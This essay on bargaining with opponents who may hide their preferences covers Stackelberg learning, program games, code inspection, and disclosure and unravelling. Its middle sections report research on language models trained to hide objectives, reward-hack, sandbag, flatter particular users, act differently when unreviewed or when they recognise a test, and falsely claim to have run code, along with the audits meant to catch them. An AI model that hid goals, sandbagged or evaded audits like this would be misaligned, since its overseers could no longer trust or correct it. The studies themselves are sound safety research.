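The seller's problem is that she uses what she learns straight away. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, propose that the leader should wait. Suppose the follower's utility in each round is between 0 and 1, and he values each round at $\gamma$ times the one before. If she doesn't react to a choice until $D$ rounds later, the most he can gain by misleading her is worth

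$$\frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}$$

to him today, so he won't give up more than that to do it. To keep this below 0.01, she has to wait 8 rounds if $\gamma$ is 0.5, 66 rounds if it is 0.9 and 917 rounds if it is 0.99.

A third party can create the delay by holding back information about the follower's choices. Waiting lowers the leader's payoff, but Haghtalab and colleagues show that the loss can be modest. For a seller who is learning what price to charge, the delay adds a roughly fixed amount to her total loss, however long she sells. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) also uses a delay, in a harder setting where the agent can misreport its type and the leader can't see its actions.

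Delay works only if the leader is more patient than the follower. An opponent who cares as much about the distant future as about today can outlast any delay. Two sides bargaining over a single deal also may not have 66 rounds.

### Offering a menu

A leader can also make lying less attractive by announcing how she will treat each type of follower. Gan, Xu and colleagues explain this in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, and the ranger can't tell which.

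| Ranger patrols | Poacher attacks | Ranger | Poacher, type A | Poacher, type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | Area 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Area 1 | Area 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Area 2 | Area 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

If the defender knew that the attacker was type A, she would patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. He would expect 0 from attacking either area, and if he broke the tie in her favour by attacking area 1, she would get 0.5. Against type B, she would divide her time equally and get 0. Type A has a reason to behave like type B, because she would then divide her time equally and he would get 1 instead of 0 by attacking area 1. Her utility against him would fall from 0.5 to 0.

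With a menu, the ranger can prevent this by patrolling area 1 just over half the time against type B, so that type B prefers to attack area 2. This lowers her payoff against type B by only about 0.005. But if type A wants to pass for type B, he must now attack area 2 as well, which gives him a payoff of −1/3. He does better by behaving honestly, and the ranger gets about 0.25 on average instead of 0.

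The menu works because the poacher has to keep behaving like type B after the ranger commits to a strategy. If he could imitate type B until she commits and then attack area 1, his payoff would be 1 again. Gan and colleagues leave this case for later work. They expect that a menu could still guarantee the ranger what she would get from the best single strategy against both types, but in this example that is 0.

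The ranger also needs a complete list of possible types, with their probabilities, and the poacher has to believe that she will stick to the menu. With many types, even finding a menu close to the best is computationally intractable in general. The problem becomes easy if she can randomise among the options for each type and requires that honesty be every type's best choice. Randomising can also improve the menu. In an example with three types of poacher, the ranger gets at most 1/3 from an ordinary menu and 2/3 from a randomised one.

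Gan and colleagues also tested deception in randomly generated games, where a leader who trusted the follower's behaviour often did almost as well as she would have against an honest follower. One reason is that some lies help both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If the follower acts as if he slightly prefers cooperating with a cooperative leader to betraying her, she can commit to cooperating almost all of the time, and both avoid mutual betrayal.

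These simulations give a bargainer only limited reassurance. The harm grew with the number of types the follower could imitate, and the differences between the leader's methods were largest when the two sides' interests partly conflicted, as they do in bargaining.

### Looking for choices he had no reason to fake

A bargainer who can't delay or offer a menu may still have records of choices the opponent made before he expected anyone to study them, such as the shopping trips for bread and wine. Haghtalab and colleagues point out that a leader can use ordinary learning methods on a follower who doesn't know the leader is learning.

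This evidence becomes less reliable once people know that bargainers use it. A company that expects to negotiate with suppliers for decades has reason to be careful about its record from the start. It may also be able to choose which old records the other side sees. An opponent who can tell when someone is watching can fake its behaviour only at those times, much as some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test.

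A choice the opponent knew about in advance can still be good evidence if faking it would have cost him more than the lie was worth. Suppose the seller in the two-period case offers ten units in the first period and one in the second. The lie is still worth at most 36 to a buyer with $\delta = 0.9$, but refusing the first offer costs him ten times as much as before. He accepts any price up to 96.4, so she can ask for 96 and learn his value while giving up only 4 per unit. If instead the second deal were ten times as large as the first, the lie would be worth 360, and he would turn down the first unit even if it were free, provided that doing so would convince her that his value was 60.

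More generally, if he refuses a price of $p$ and could gain at most $L$ by misleading her, his true value is at most $p + L$. Otherwise he would lose more by refusing than he could gain by lying. For example, if he refused 70 and had at most 5 to gain, the good is worth no more than 75 to him. She can therefore put an upper limit on his value without knowing whether he was faking, as long as she can estimate the most he had to gain.

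The ranger should look at how much the options differed for the poacher, because he may lose nothing by faking a choice that matters to her. When she patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time, the type A poacher expects a payoff of 0 from either area, so he can attack whichever one supports his lie. She gets 0.5 if he attacks area 1 and about −0.5 if he attacks area 2, but she learns little from his choice about what he wants.

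Records of the opponent's dealings with many other people can help if he would have needed to tell them different lies. For example, he may act as if a loaf were worth only half a bottle of wine to him when he trades with a baker, and as if a bottle were worth only half a loaf when he trades with a wine merchant. If the baker and the merchant compare their records, they will see that the two valuations can't both be true, unless his tastes or supplies changed between the trades.

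But if the same lie works on every seller, sharing records gives the buyer more reason to tell it. Suppose ten sellers will each deal with him in the second period, and all of them see whether he accepts the first price. Appearing to have a value of 60 now gains him 360 instead of 36, while refusing the first price costs him the same as before.

Sellers can compare records only if they know the records belong to the same buyer. Chen and colleagues warn that people can create false identities online quickly and cheaply. A buyer could therefore refuse high prices under one name to build a record suggesting that he values the goods little. He could then buy what he needs under another name.

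## What can be learned from an opponent's source code or network weights?

A seller who distrusts a buyer's record of past choices may have better evidence if the buyer is a computer program. She could read its source code and work out how it will behave.

Game theorists study this situation in program games. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) introduced a version in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the text of the other program and then acts for its owner.

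In one prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they betray each other, while someone who betrays a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. Each player normally gets more by betraying, whatever the other does. But if both submit a program that cooperates only when the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise betrays, they both get 2. A player who switches to any other program will be betrayed and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

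Tennenholtz proved that similar programs can support almost any outcome, as long as each player gets at least the minimum the others could hold him to. When two people divide a good, that includes every possible split. Both could submit a program that accepts a 90–10 split when it meets an exact copy of itself and demands everything otherwise. Two sides that can read each other's code can therefore enforce an agreement, but they still have to choose which one.

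It doesn't show them what the other side wants either, because these programs only compare texts. That also makes the programs fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect against it, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

### The same behaviour from different code

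To learn about an opponent's values, the seller has to understand the code rather than compare it with her own. Suppose that a buyer's program can receive four prices. Here is one way to write it:

```
def utility(price):
    return 60 - price

def answer(price):
    if utility(price) >= 0:
        return "accept"
    return "refuse"
```

And here is another:

```
RULES = {50: "accept", 60: "accept", 70: "refuse", 80: "refuse"}

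def answer(price):
    return RULES[price]
```

Both programs accept prices of 50 and 60 and refuse 70 and 80, so the seller can predict either one perfectly. But the program with the table contains no utility function. She could guess that the good is worth between 60 and 70 to the program's owner only by assuming that the rules serve his preferences. She would need the same assumption to infer his preferences from watching him shop.

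A seller may learn less than she expects from the utility function in a buyer's program. If the programmer replaced `60 - price` with `(60 - price) ** 3`, the program would still accept and refuse the same prices, because it only checks whether the result is negative. But the cubed function describes a buyer who enjoys risk, and this changes the Nash solution. If the good is worth 40 to the seller, the solution is a price of 50 with the original function and 45 with the cubed one. A buyer could therefore add the exponent just to mislead sellers who copy his function into a bargaining rule. To guard against this, the seller should ignore any part of the function that doesn't affect the program's choices, which includes the exponent unless the program also chooses between gambles.

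The program's values may also differ from its owner's. A buyer who would pay 100 could submit either of these programs, and the program really would refuse to pay 70. This commits him to a low price, much as the bet did for Schelling's house buyer, and letting the seller read the code makes the commitment more convincing.

### What no checker can decide

A seller cannot build a tool that reads any program and always correctly predicts whether it will accept a price of 70. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1953. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

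To see why, suppose the seller had a perfect checker for programs that accept 70. She could take any program $M$ and write a buyer that runs $M$ first, then accepts 70 if $M$ finishes. By checking this buyer, she could determine whether $M$ finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) wanted their programs to detect whether an opponent's action depends on its private random numbers. Because of Rice's theorem, they settled for detecting whether the opponent reads those numbers at all. This test also flags harmless programs that read the numbers and then ignore them.

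A cautious test like this is good enough for a bargainer. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but she only needs to check her opponent's, and she can treat an inconclusive result as a reason for distrust. Some programs are very easy to check. The programs in Tennenholtz's paper, for example, always finish because they contain no loops.

An opponent who wants her trust can write his own code so that it is easy to check. He could store his value for the good in one place and use that number both to declare his value and to answer offers. She could then easily see that he will accept any price up to the value he declares, but she still couldn't tell whether his owner would have paid more.

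### Running the opponent, or proving things about it

She could also find out what a program will do by running it. If prices are whole numbers from 0 to 100 and the buyer accepts everything up to some limit, she can find the limit in seven runs by halving the range each time. She doesn't need to understand the code, and no run affects the next if she starts each one with a fresh copy.

If two programs each run the other before acting, neither will ever finish. Cooper and colleagues describe a solution that Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 for the prisoner's dilemma. With a small probability $\varepsilon$, his program cooperates without running the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent and copies the opponent's move. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, two such programs run each other in a chain that is 20 programs long on average. The last one cooperates without running its opponent, and the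 others copy it. Against an opponent that always betrays, the program cooperates only 5% of the time.

With three players, the number of programs the method runs can grow exponentially. If each program runs two others with probability 0.95 each, it starts 1.9 new programs on average, so there would be about 600 programs ten levels down. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine in advance how deep the chain will go.

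Running an opponent's program is informative only if the program can't detect the test. Otherwise it could cooperate during the test and defect afterwards. Cooper and colleagues designed their programs so that they can't detect when they are being simulated.

A proof can cover every situation, including those nobody thought of testing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as its logic is sound.

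Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, though this isn't obvious because each is looking for a proof about the other. The result follows from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic: if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. By FairBot's design, if there is a proof that the two FairBots cooperate, they will cooperate. Löb's theorem then implies that there is such a proof, so they find it. This works even if they have different code or use different programming languages.

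FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely betray that program. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that its opponent would betray a program that always betrays.

A real program can't search for proofs forever, so the short Python programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) stop after checking every possible proof of up to $k$ characters. One of these programs cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will betray it. Against an opponent that always betrays, it cooperates and loses if $k$ is 10, because the proof is longer than that. If $k$ is a billion, it finds the proof and betrays.

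A program that betrays its opponent unless it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate is safe from exploitation, whatever the limit on its proof search. An opponent who wants the program to cooperate must make their own cooperation easy to prove. Critch and colleagues think such programs could encourage others to write code that is easy to understand.

A bargainer could use the same default by dealing only with programs that provably accept any price up to the value they declare. But her proof would still be about the program's actions, so both the table of rules and the explicit utility function could pass the test.

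### Is this the code that will run?

In a program game, a computer runs the two players' programs, so neither player can show one program and use another. Real bargainers usually have no such guarantee. An opponent could send the seller a simple, honest program and bargain with a different one. Studying the code more carefully wouldn't help the seller, because nothing in it might show that the opponent is using another program.

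A negotiator who has read her opponent's code could ask for evidence that the opponent's computer is running it. Some processors support remote attestation, which means they can calculate a fingerprint of the program they have loaded and sign it with a secret key built in by the manufacturer. If the fingerprint matches the code she has read, she knows that a genuine chip is running that code, provided that she trusts the manufacturer and nobody has stolen the key. But the opponent could run that program and ignore what it decides, so she should insist that the program control something that matters, such as the account that will pay her.

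The two sides could instead build a new agent together, check every line of its code, and put it in charge of the resources they are bargaining over. Their own code would matter much less, because the new agent would make the decisions. But they would have to tell it what they want, and either side could still lie about its utility function.

Lying to the new agent is riskier than lying in a single negotiation, because the agent may keep acting on the lie after circumstances change. The liar in the earlier example wanted deal C and claimed that A and B were worse for him than no deal. If C becomes impossible before the new agent chooses, it will choose no deal, and he will get 0 instead of the 6 he would have got from B by being honest. If C remains possible, he gets 9. So the lie is worth telling only if he thinks the chance of losing C is less than a third.

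The seller could also watch the opponent rebuild himself. He hands over his code, they start it on a new machine that both have inspected, and the old version gives the new one control of his resources. He could still submit code that isn't his, but if it had very different values, he would be giving his resources to an agent that would use them for something he didn't want. However, he could submit code that shares his values but bargains harder, like the delegate with the linear utility function. He might also keep some resources, or a second copy of himself, somewhere she doesn't know about.

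### Networks in which no line states a goal

Even if the code is authentic, it may not contain anything that looks like a goal. The code that runs a large language model, a neural network that produces text, can be quite short, and two models that behave very differently can share it. They differ in their weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a large network will do.

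Researchers have therefore tried auditing models. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it.

This is encouraging, but the experiment tested only one model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Sheshadri and colleagues report another experiment, in which some models deliberately did badly on tests and investigators couldn't identify them by asking questions and reading the answers. Several other methods looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after they knew which models were underperforming. A bargainer has to judge her opponent without knowing whether he is being deceptive.

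Sheshadri and colleagues wanted a test that others could repeat, so they trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and then trained them not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which a negotiator might want to know about. Another language model then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

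The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many different openings, which the target then continued as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped less, and they did slightly worse than conversation alone on the models with the strongest training against confession. Success also depended on how a model had acquired its behaviour, and the average across all tools was 22.2% for the hardest group.

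An audit can work without any understanding of the weights. In one case, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers from the company Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. It then used a tool that made the model write what a user might say. The model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, so the investigator thought to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two of the models.

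An audit that finds nothing is weak evidence of honesty. Suppose a bargainer thinks there is a 50% chance that her opponent has a hidden goal, and her audit never raises a false alarm. A clean result should lower her estimate only to about 30% if the audit finds 58% of hidden goals, and only to about 44% if it finds 22.2%. In practice, she would also have to decide which of the audit's ten guesses to believe.

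### Newer audits

Some methods have since done better on these models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes pushing a model's internal activity towards honesty, which raised the success rate from about 43% to 83–91%. But the researchers tested this only on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, which are the easier kind to audit.

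*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small addition to a model that makes the model describe its own hidden behaviour, and reports that this outperforms all the earlier tools. The method takes a lot of preparation. *WaXup* (2026), which develops a similar method, starts with 520 versions of the same model whose behaviours the researchers already know.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, guessed that a model would relearn a behaviour it already had more easily than it would learn a new one. They trained models to misbehave only when told that nobody would review their answers. In one case, the model stopped warning people about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of trick prompt couldn't distinguish these models from well-behaved ones. Kane and colleagues then trained each model further on open examples of the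 bad behaviour, but let only about 5% of its parameters change. The models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the well-behaved ones.

The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. The model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the numbers free to change, its score for this behaviour was 64% of its score with full training. The figure was 0% for lashing out in anger and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in the model.

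This result is promising for bargainers, because an opponent might also behave well only when he thinks someone is checking. But the auditor has to guess the behaviour in advance and train the model several times, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. More generally, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools which find planted behaviours may not find those that arise naturally.

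### Reading thoughts as text

A bargainer can sometimes uncover a single fact by translating an opponent's internal activity into words. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a model that is hiding the user's gender refuses to reveal it when the user asks, but its internal activity during the refusal points strongly to "female".

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* are a more general approach. One copy of a model describes its internal activity in ordinary language, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. In an auditing game with a model that had a hidden motivation, the method succeeded 12–15% of the time. Dubach (2026) says in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that this was four to five times better than the alternatives.

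A description can be good enough for reconstruction and still contain false claims. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether such descriptions could separate a true account of a model's activity from a false one. The true account won all 320 comparisons when the false one came from different activity, but only 56–64% of comparisons when the false one was a fluent copy of the true account with one to four claims changed.

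This weakness matters a lot in bargaining because two accounts of a buyer can differ only in whether he would pay 100 or 60, and the seller's profit depends on which is true.

### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

A bargaining rule needs numbers rather than a description. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to get them in *Utility Engineering* by asking 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

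They then fitted a utility function to these choices. Each outcome $x$ has an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict a choice between $x$ and $y$, they compared the gap between the two averages with how much the utilities vary:

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The probability that the model chooses $x$ is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of $z$. If $z$ is 0, the model is equally likely to choose either outcome, and if $z$ is 1, it chooses $x$ about 84% of the time.

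Larger models had more consistent preferences. For the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples formed a loop of inconsistent preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, as Nash's theory requires. Mazeika and colleagues could estimate a model's utilities from its internal activity with a simple linear formula, which also worked better for larger models.

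When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is far better than chance, but a bargainer relying on the fitted function would still often mispredict the model's choices.

The answers also depend on how the researcher asks. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested whether 30 models changed their choices when the options swapped places or when the labels changed from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y". It interprets a changed choice as a reaction to the wording rather than a preference.

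Mazeika and colleagues average a model's choices over both orders of the options, which can hide a bias toward one position. A model that always picks the first option would choose each outcome half the time, so the fitted utility function would show it as indifferent between all outcomes. Averaging can also mix several sets of preferences into one. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model's choices are easier to predict if we assume that it switches between several rankings. If it does switch, it has no single true utility function for a bargaining rule to use.

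Economists have a more direct way to measure a model's attitude to risk. Before a language model picks a word, it gives every possible word a score. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presents a model with a menu of labelled options and treats each label's score as the utility of that option. All the models it tested were risk-averse. To check the method, the researchers trained a model to have a particular attitude to risk, then accurately recovered that attitude from choices the model hadn't seen in training.

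The same check shows that an owner can give a model any attitude to risk before letting anyone inspect it. Under the Nash solution, he would want the model to look less risk-averse than he is. The method also measures only the model's immediate answers, and the model may choose differently after reasoning about a deal.

When a model bargains for a client, the client's instructions, such as "don't pay more than 60", would be in the text the model receives and not in its weights. An inspector could therefore understand the weights perfectly and still not know the client's limit or what other offers the client has.

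### When the model recognises a test

Anyone questioning a model also has to worry that it will recognise the questions as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

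Models can often recognise a test when asked, but that doesn't show that they behave differently because of it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that said they were being tested hardly changed their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to judge a model's values because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

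Access to the weights helps here because it lets researchers adjust a model's internal activity directly, which they could not do just by talking to it. In another experiment that the same paper cites, researchers trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during the test as it did with real users.

### A short look at the weights

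If an opponent let a bargainer examine its weights for an hour but not keep a copy, she couldn't use many of the best methods unless she had prepared in advance. She wouldn't have time to train hundreds of versions of the model, or to retrain it several times for every behaviour she suspected. If the opponent had adapted a public model, she could practise on that one beforehand and bring her tools.

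Without the weights, she would lose less than one might expect, because the best tools in Sheshadri and colleagues' test needed only control over the text that the model received. An hour of that control might be more useful to her than an hour with the weights.

Her task is also easier than that of an auditor looking for any hidden goal, because she needs to know only how the opponent values the proposed deals. With deals A, B and C and the option of no deal, there are six pairs to compare. Asking the model about each pair ten times in both orders takes 120 questions, and having it choose between a few lotteries over these outcomes would show how strong its preferences are. If the model usually preferred B to no deal, she would have evidence against a claim that B was unacceptable, though a well-prepared liar could have trained it to give the opposite answer.

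She should also record a fingerprint of the weights and ask for proof that the same weights are in use when the talks begin. Otherwise the opponent could show her one model and bargain with another. Even then, she would need to see the instructions the model receives during the talks, since a single new line could change the highest price it will pay.

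## Does refusing to trade with opaque opponents make them disclose?

A bargainer can read an opponent's code or query his network only if he lets her. If she refuses to trade with opaque opponents, as Armstrong suggested in *Lying in negotiations*, an opponent who wants the trade has a reason to give her access. But sometimes she doesn't need to refuse, because an opponent's silence can reveal what he is hiding.

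### How silence gives a buyer away

Refusing to trade with an opaque opponent makes him disclose if he has proof, meaning evidence that he can withhold but can't fake. For example, a buyer who has signed a contract to resell a good for 6 can show the contract to prove that the good is worth 6 to him.

Suppose that a good costs the seller nothing and is worth a whole number from 1 to 10 to the buyer, with each number equally likely. She charges half of what she believes it is worth to him, going by the average if she isn't sure. If no buyer shows any proof, the average is 5.5 and the price is 2.75. A buyer at 5 can then lower his price to 2.50 by proving his value, and everyone below him can get an even lower price. Once these buyers have disclosed, the seller knows that a silent buyer must be at 6 or above, so she raises the price of silence:

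| Buyers still silent | Average value | Price if silent | Who now prefers to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 2.75 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | 4.00 | 6 and 7 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 4.50 | 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 4.75 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00 | nobody |

The buyer at 10 pays 5 whether he discloses or not. Economists call this process unravelling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed it in 1981. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) explain in *From Design to Disclosure* that it happens because any group that stays silent contains someone who would do better by leaving it. If buyers expect the seller to charge 5 to anyone who stays silent, everyone below 10 will disclose straight away, without going through the steps one at a time.

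The seller learns every buyer's value without refusing any sale, but only if every buyer can prove his value and loses nothing by doing so.

### Buyers who can't afford to be open

Suppose half of the buyers at each value have no proof of what the good is worth to them. One buyer may have a resale contract, while another just likes the good. A silent buyer could now be hiding a value of 10, or could value the good at 2 and have no way to prove it.

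In equilibrium, buyers with proof disclose it if their value is from 1 to 6 and stay silent if it is from 7 to 10. Buyers without proof also stay silent. The silent buyers' average value is about 6.36, so they pay about 3.18. A buyer with proof of a value of 10 pays 1.82 less by staying silent, because the seller can't tell them apart from buyers who have no proof.

Honest buyers who value the good at 1, 2 or 3 but have no proof can't buy it, because the price of 3.18 is more than it is worth to them. If the seller realises this and leaves them out of her average, the price for the other silent buyers rises to 3.80. Ronald Dye analysed this kind of failure in 1985. An AI system whose weights nobody can interpret might be in the same position as these honest buyers.

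Buyers may also stay silent because proof costs money. If it costs 0.40, the buyers at 9 and 10 both stay silent. With proof, the buyer at 9 would pay 4.90 in total, 4.50 for the good and 0.40 for the proof, which is more than the 4.75 he pays by staying silent. If proof costs 0.60, the buyer at 1 stays silent too, because he would gain only 0.50 from the sale. His silence lowers the average value among silent buyers, so the buyers from 6 to 10 can all stay silent and pay about 3.42.

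Sometimes an opponent can't prove one thing without exposing another. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries on the verge of war over territory. Country 1 offers a split, and they fight if country 2 refuses it. Say the territory is worth 1 and fighting reduces each country's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that country 2's army is strong.

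A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from a war, and a weak one expects 0.2. Country 1 could offer 0.6, which either would accept, and keep 0.4 for itself. But it does better by offering 0.2. A weak opponent accepts this and leaves it 0.8, while a strong one fights and leaves it an expected 0.2, so it gets 0.44 on average. The countries therefore go to war whenever country 2 is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), a longer version of the paper, gives the general condition for this. If $p_S$ and $p_W$ are the strong and weak armies' chances of winning and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of fighting, country 1 risks war when its estimate of the chance that country 2 is strong is below

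$$\frac{p_S - p_W}{p_S - p_W + c_1 + c_2}$$

which is two-thirds here.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to see its army, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 wouldn't risk attacking the weak point on a guess, but it would attack if it knew the location. Suppose the attack would lower country 2's payoff by 0.15. After the inspection, country 1 would offer 0.6 and then attack, leaving country 2 with 0.45. Country 2 does better by staying silent and fighting, even though an inspection would show that it is strong.

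If country 2 could show its strength without revealing its weak point, it would lose nothing by doing so. A bargainer who demands proof should therefore ask for no more than she needs. DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that such partial disclosure may be difficult with a neural network, because an inspector might not be able to look at one part without seeing everything else.

Silence is also harder to interpret when an opponent could be hiding very different things. In another of their examples, a village lies along the left and bottom edges of a square mountain, and its warriors are camped on the slopes. The attackers want to land close to the warriors, while the village wants them to land as far from its houses as possible. If the warriors are camped near the left edge, disclosing this would bring the attackers close to the houses there. If the village says nothing, the attackers don't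 know which edge the camp is near, so they land somewhere in between, further from both edges. In equilibrium, the village stays silent about 62% of the possible camp locations. The attackers can't punish silence by assuming the worst because they don't know which worst case to assume.

### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Unravelling also requires the seller to be suspicious enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a laboratory game where one player had private information and chose whether to disclose it to the other. The informed players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected the other players to act, and these expectations were accurate on average.

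Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. In the example with ten values, a seller who inferred nothing from silence would keep charging 2.75. Everyone with a value from 6 to 10 would then stay silent, and she would earn an average of 1.25 less from each of them than if they had disclosed.

Learning from experience may be harder in real bargaining than in a laboratory. A seller usually doesn't find out how much the good was worth to a silent buyer, so she may keep charging too little without noticing. A program that applied the formula for pricing to silent buyers wouldn't need this feedback, but it would need to know how many buyers have no proof.

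### Openness has to pay

The ten buyers disclosed because the seller charged each of them only half of what the good was worth to him. Suppose instead she can charge whatever she likes, and the buyer can only accept or refuse. If he proves his value is 7, she charges 7 and he gains nothing.

Buyers then have little reason to disclose, and Ali and colleagues show that almost any outcome is possible. If everyone stays silent, the seller maximizes her average profit, at 3, by charging 5. Buyers with values above 5 gain from this, and the others wouldn't gain by disclosing, so universal silence is an equilibrium. Universal disclosure is also an equilibrium if the seller assumes that anyone who stays silent has a value of 10.

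Buyers can also give proof that is true but vague. Suppose buyers with values from 4 to 7 prove only that their value is in that range. The seller's best price for this group is 4, because a higher price would lose her too many sales. If the other groups are 1, 2 to 3, and 8 to 10, her best prices for them are 1, 2 and 8. Everyone buys. On average, the buyers gain 1 and the seller earns 4.5, instead of the 3 she would get if they all stayed silent.

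A buyer whose value is 8 can't join the group from 4 to 7, because he can't prove that his value is in that range. He could offer another vague proof, such as that his value is between 1 and 8, but he gains nothing if the seller responds to unexpected proof by charging the highest value it allows.

Ali and colleagues prove a more general result for values that vary continuously. Suppose an outsider knows the buyer's value and commits in advance to a rule for what to tell the seller. Nearly any combination of average payoffs that such a rule could produce is also possible when buyers decide for themselves what to disclose. The result requires that a buyer never gains by revealing his exact value, and that the seller can discourage any unexpected message by assuming the worst about whoever sent it.

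The problem also arises when no money is involved. Ali and colleagues discuss negotiations over a policy, in which one side makes a proposal and the other can veto it. Suppose the proposer wants the policy to be as high a number as possible, the vetoer's ideal is 3, and a veto keeps the policy at 0. If the vetoer proves that his ideal is 3, the proposer will choose 6, the highest policy he would accept, because it is as far from his ideal as 0.

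A bargainer who wants her opponent to disclose his true utility function has to offer him something in return, such as the Nash solution calculated from that function. The opponent also has to believe that she will honour the offer once she knows what he values.

### Refusal is a blunt instrument

Threatening to refuse a trade gives opponents less reason to disclose than raising the price a little with each new suspicion, because refusal leaves the bargainer only two options, to trade or not. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova and Zhang, 2025) shows that full disclosure can fail when the recipient of the information has only a limited number of responses.

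Suppose a manufacturer is deciding whether to work with a supplier. The partnership would be worth between 1 and 10 to her, with each whole number equally likely, and she could instead choose another project worth 5. If the supplier would stay silent whatever the partnership's value, the partnership is worth 5.5 on average, so she accepts. The supplier then has no reason to disclose anything.

If her other project is worth 7, she refuses silent suppliers, so they have to give her some proof of their value, but not much. If suppliers from 4 to 10 all prove only that they are worth at least 4, their average is 7, which is just enough for her to accept them. The best suppliers could prove more, but they would gain nothing because she already accepts them. She also accepts the suppliers at 4, 5 and 6, whom she would have refused if she had known their exact values. To avoid this, she would have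 to insist on exact proof and refuse suppliers who gave less, even when their average was high enough.

Refusing to trade can also lower the seller's profit. In the example where half of the buyers have no proof, she earns an average of about 2.27 per buyer by charging silent buyers 3.18. If she refuses to sell to silent buyers instead, everyone with proof discloses, but she loses every sale to the other half and her average profit falls to about 1.38.

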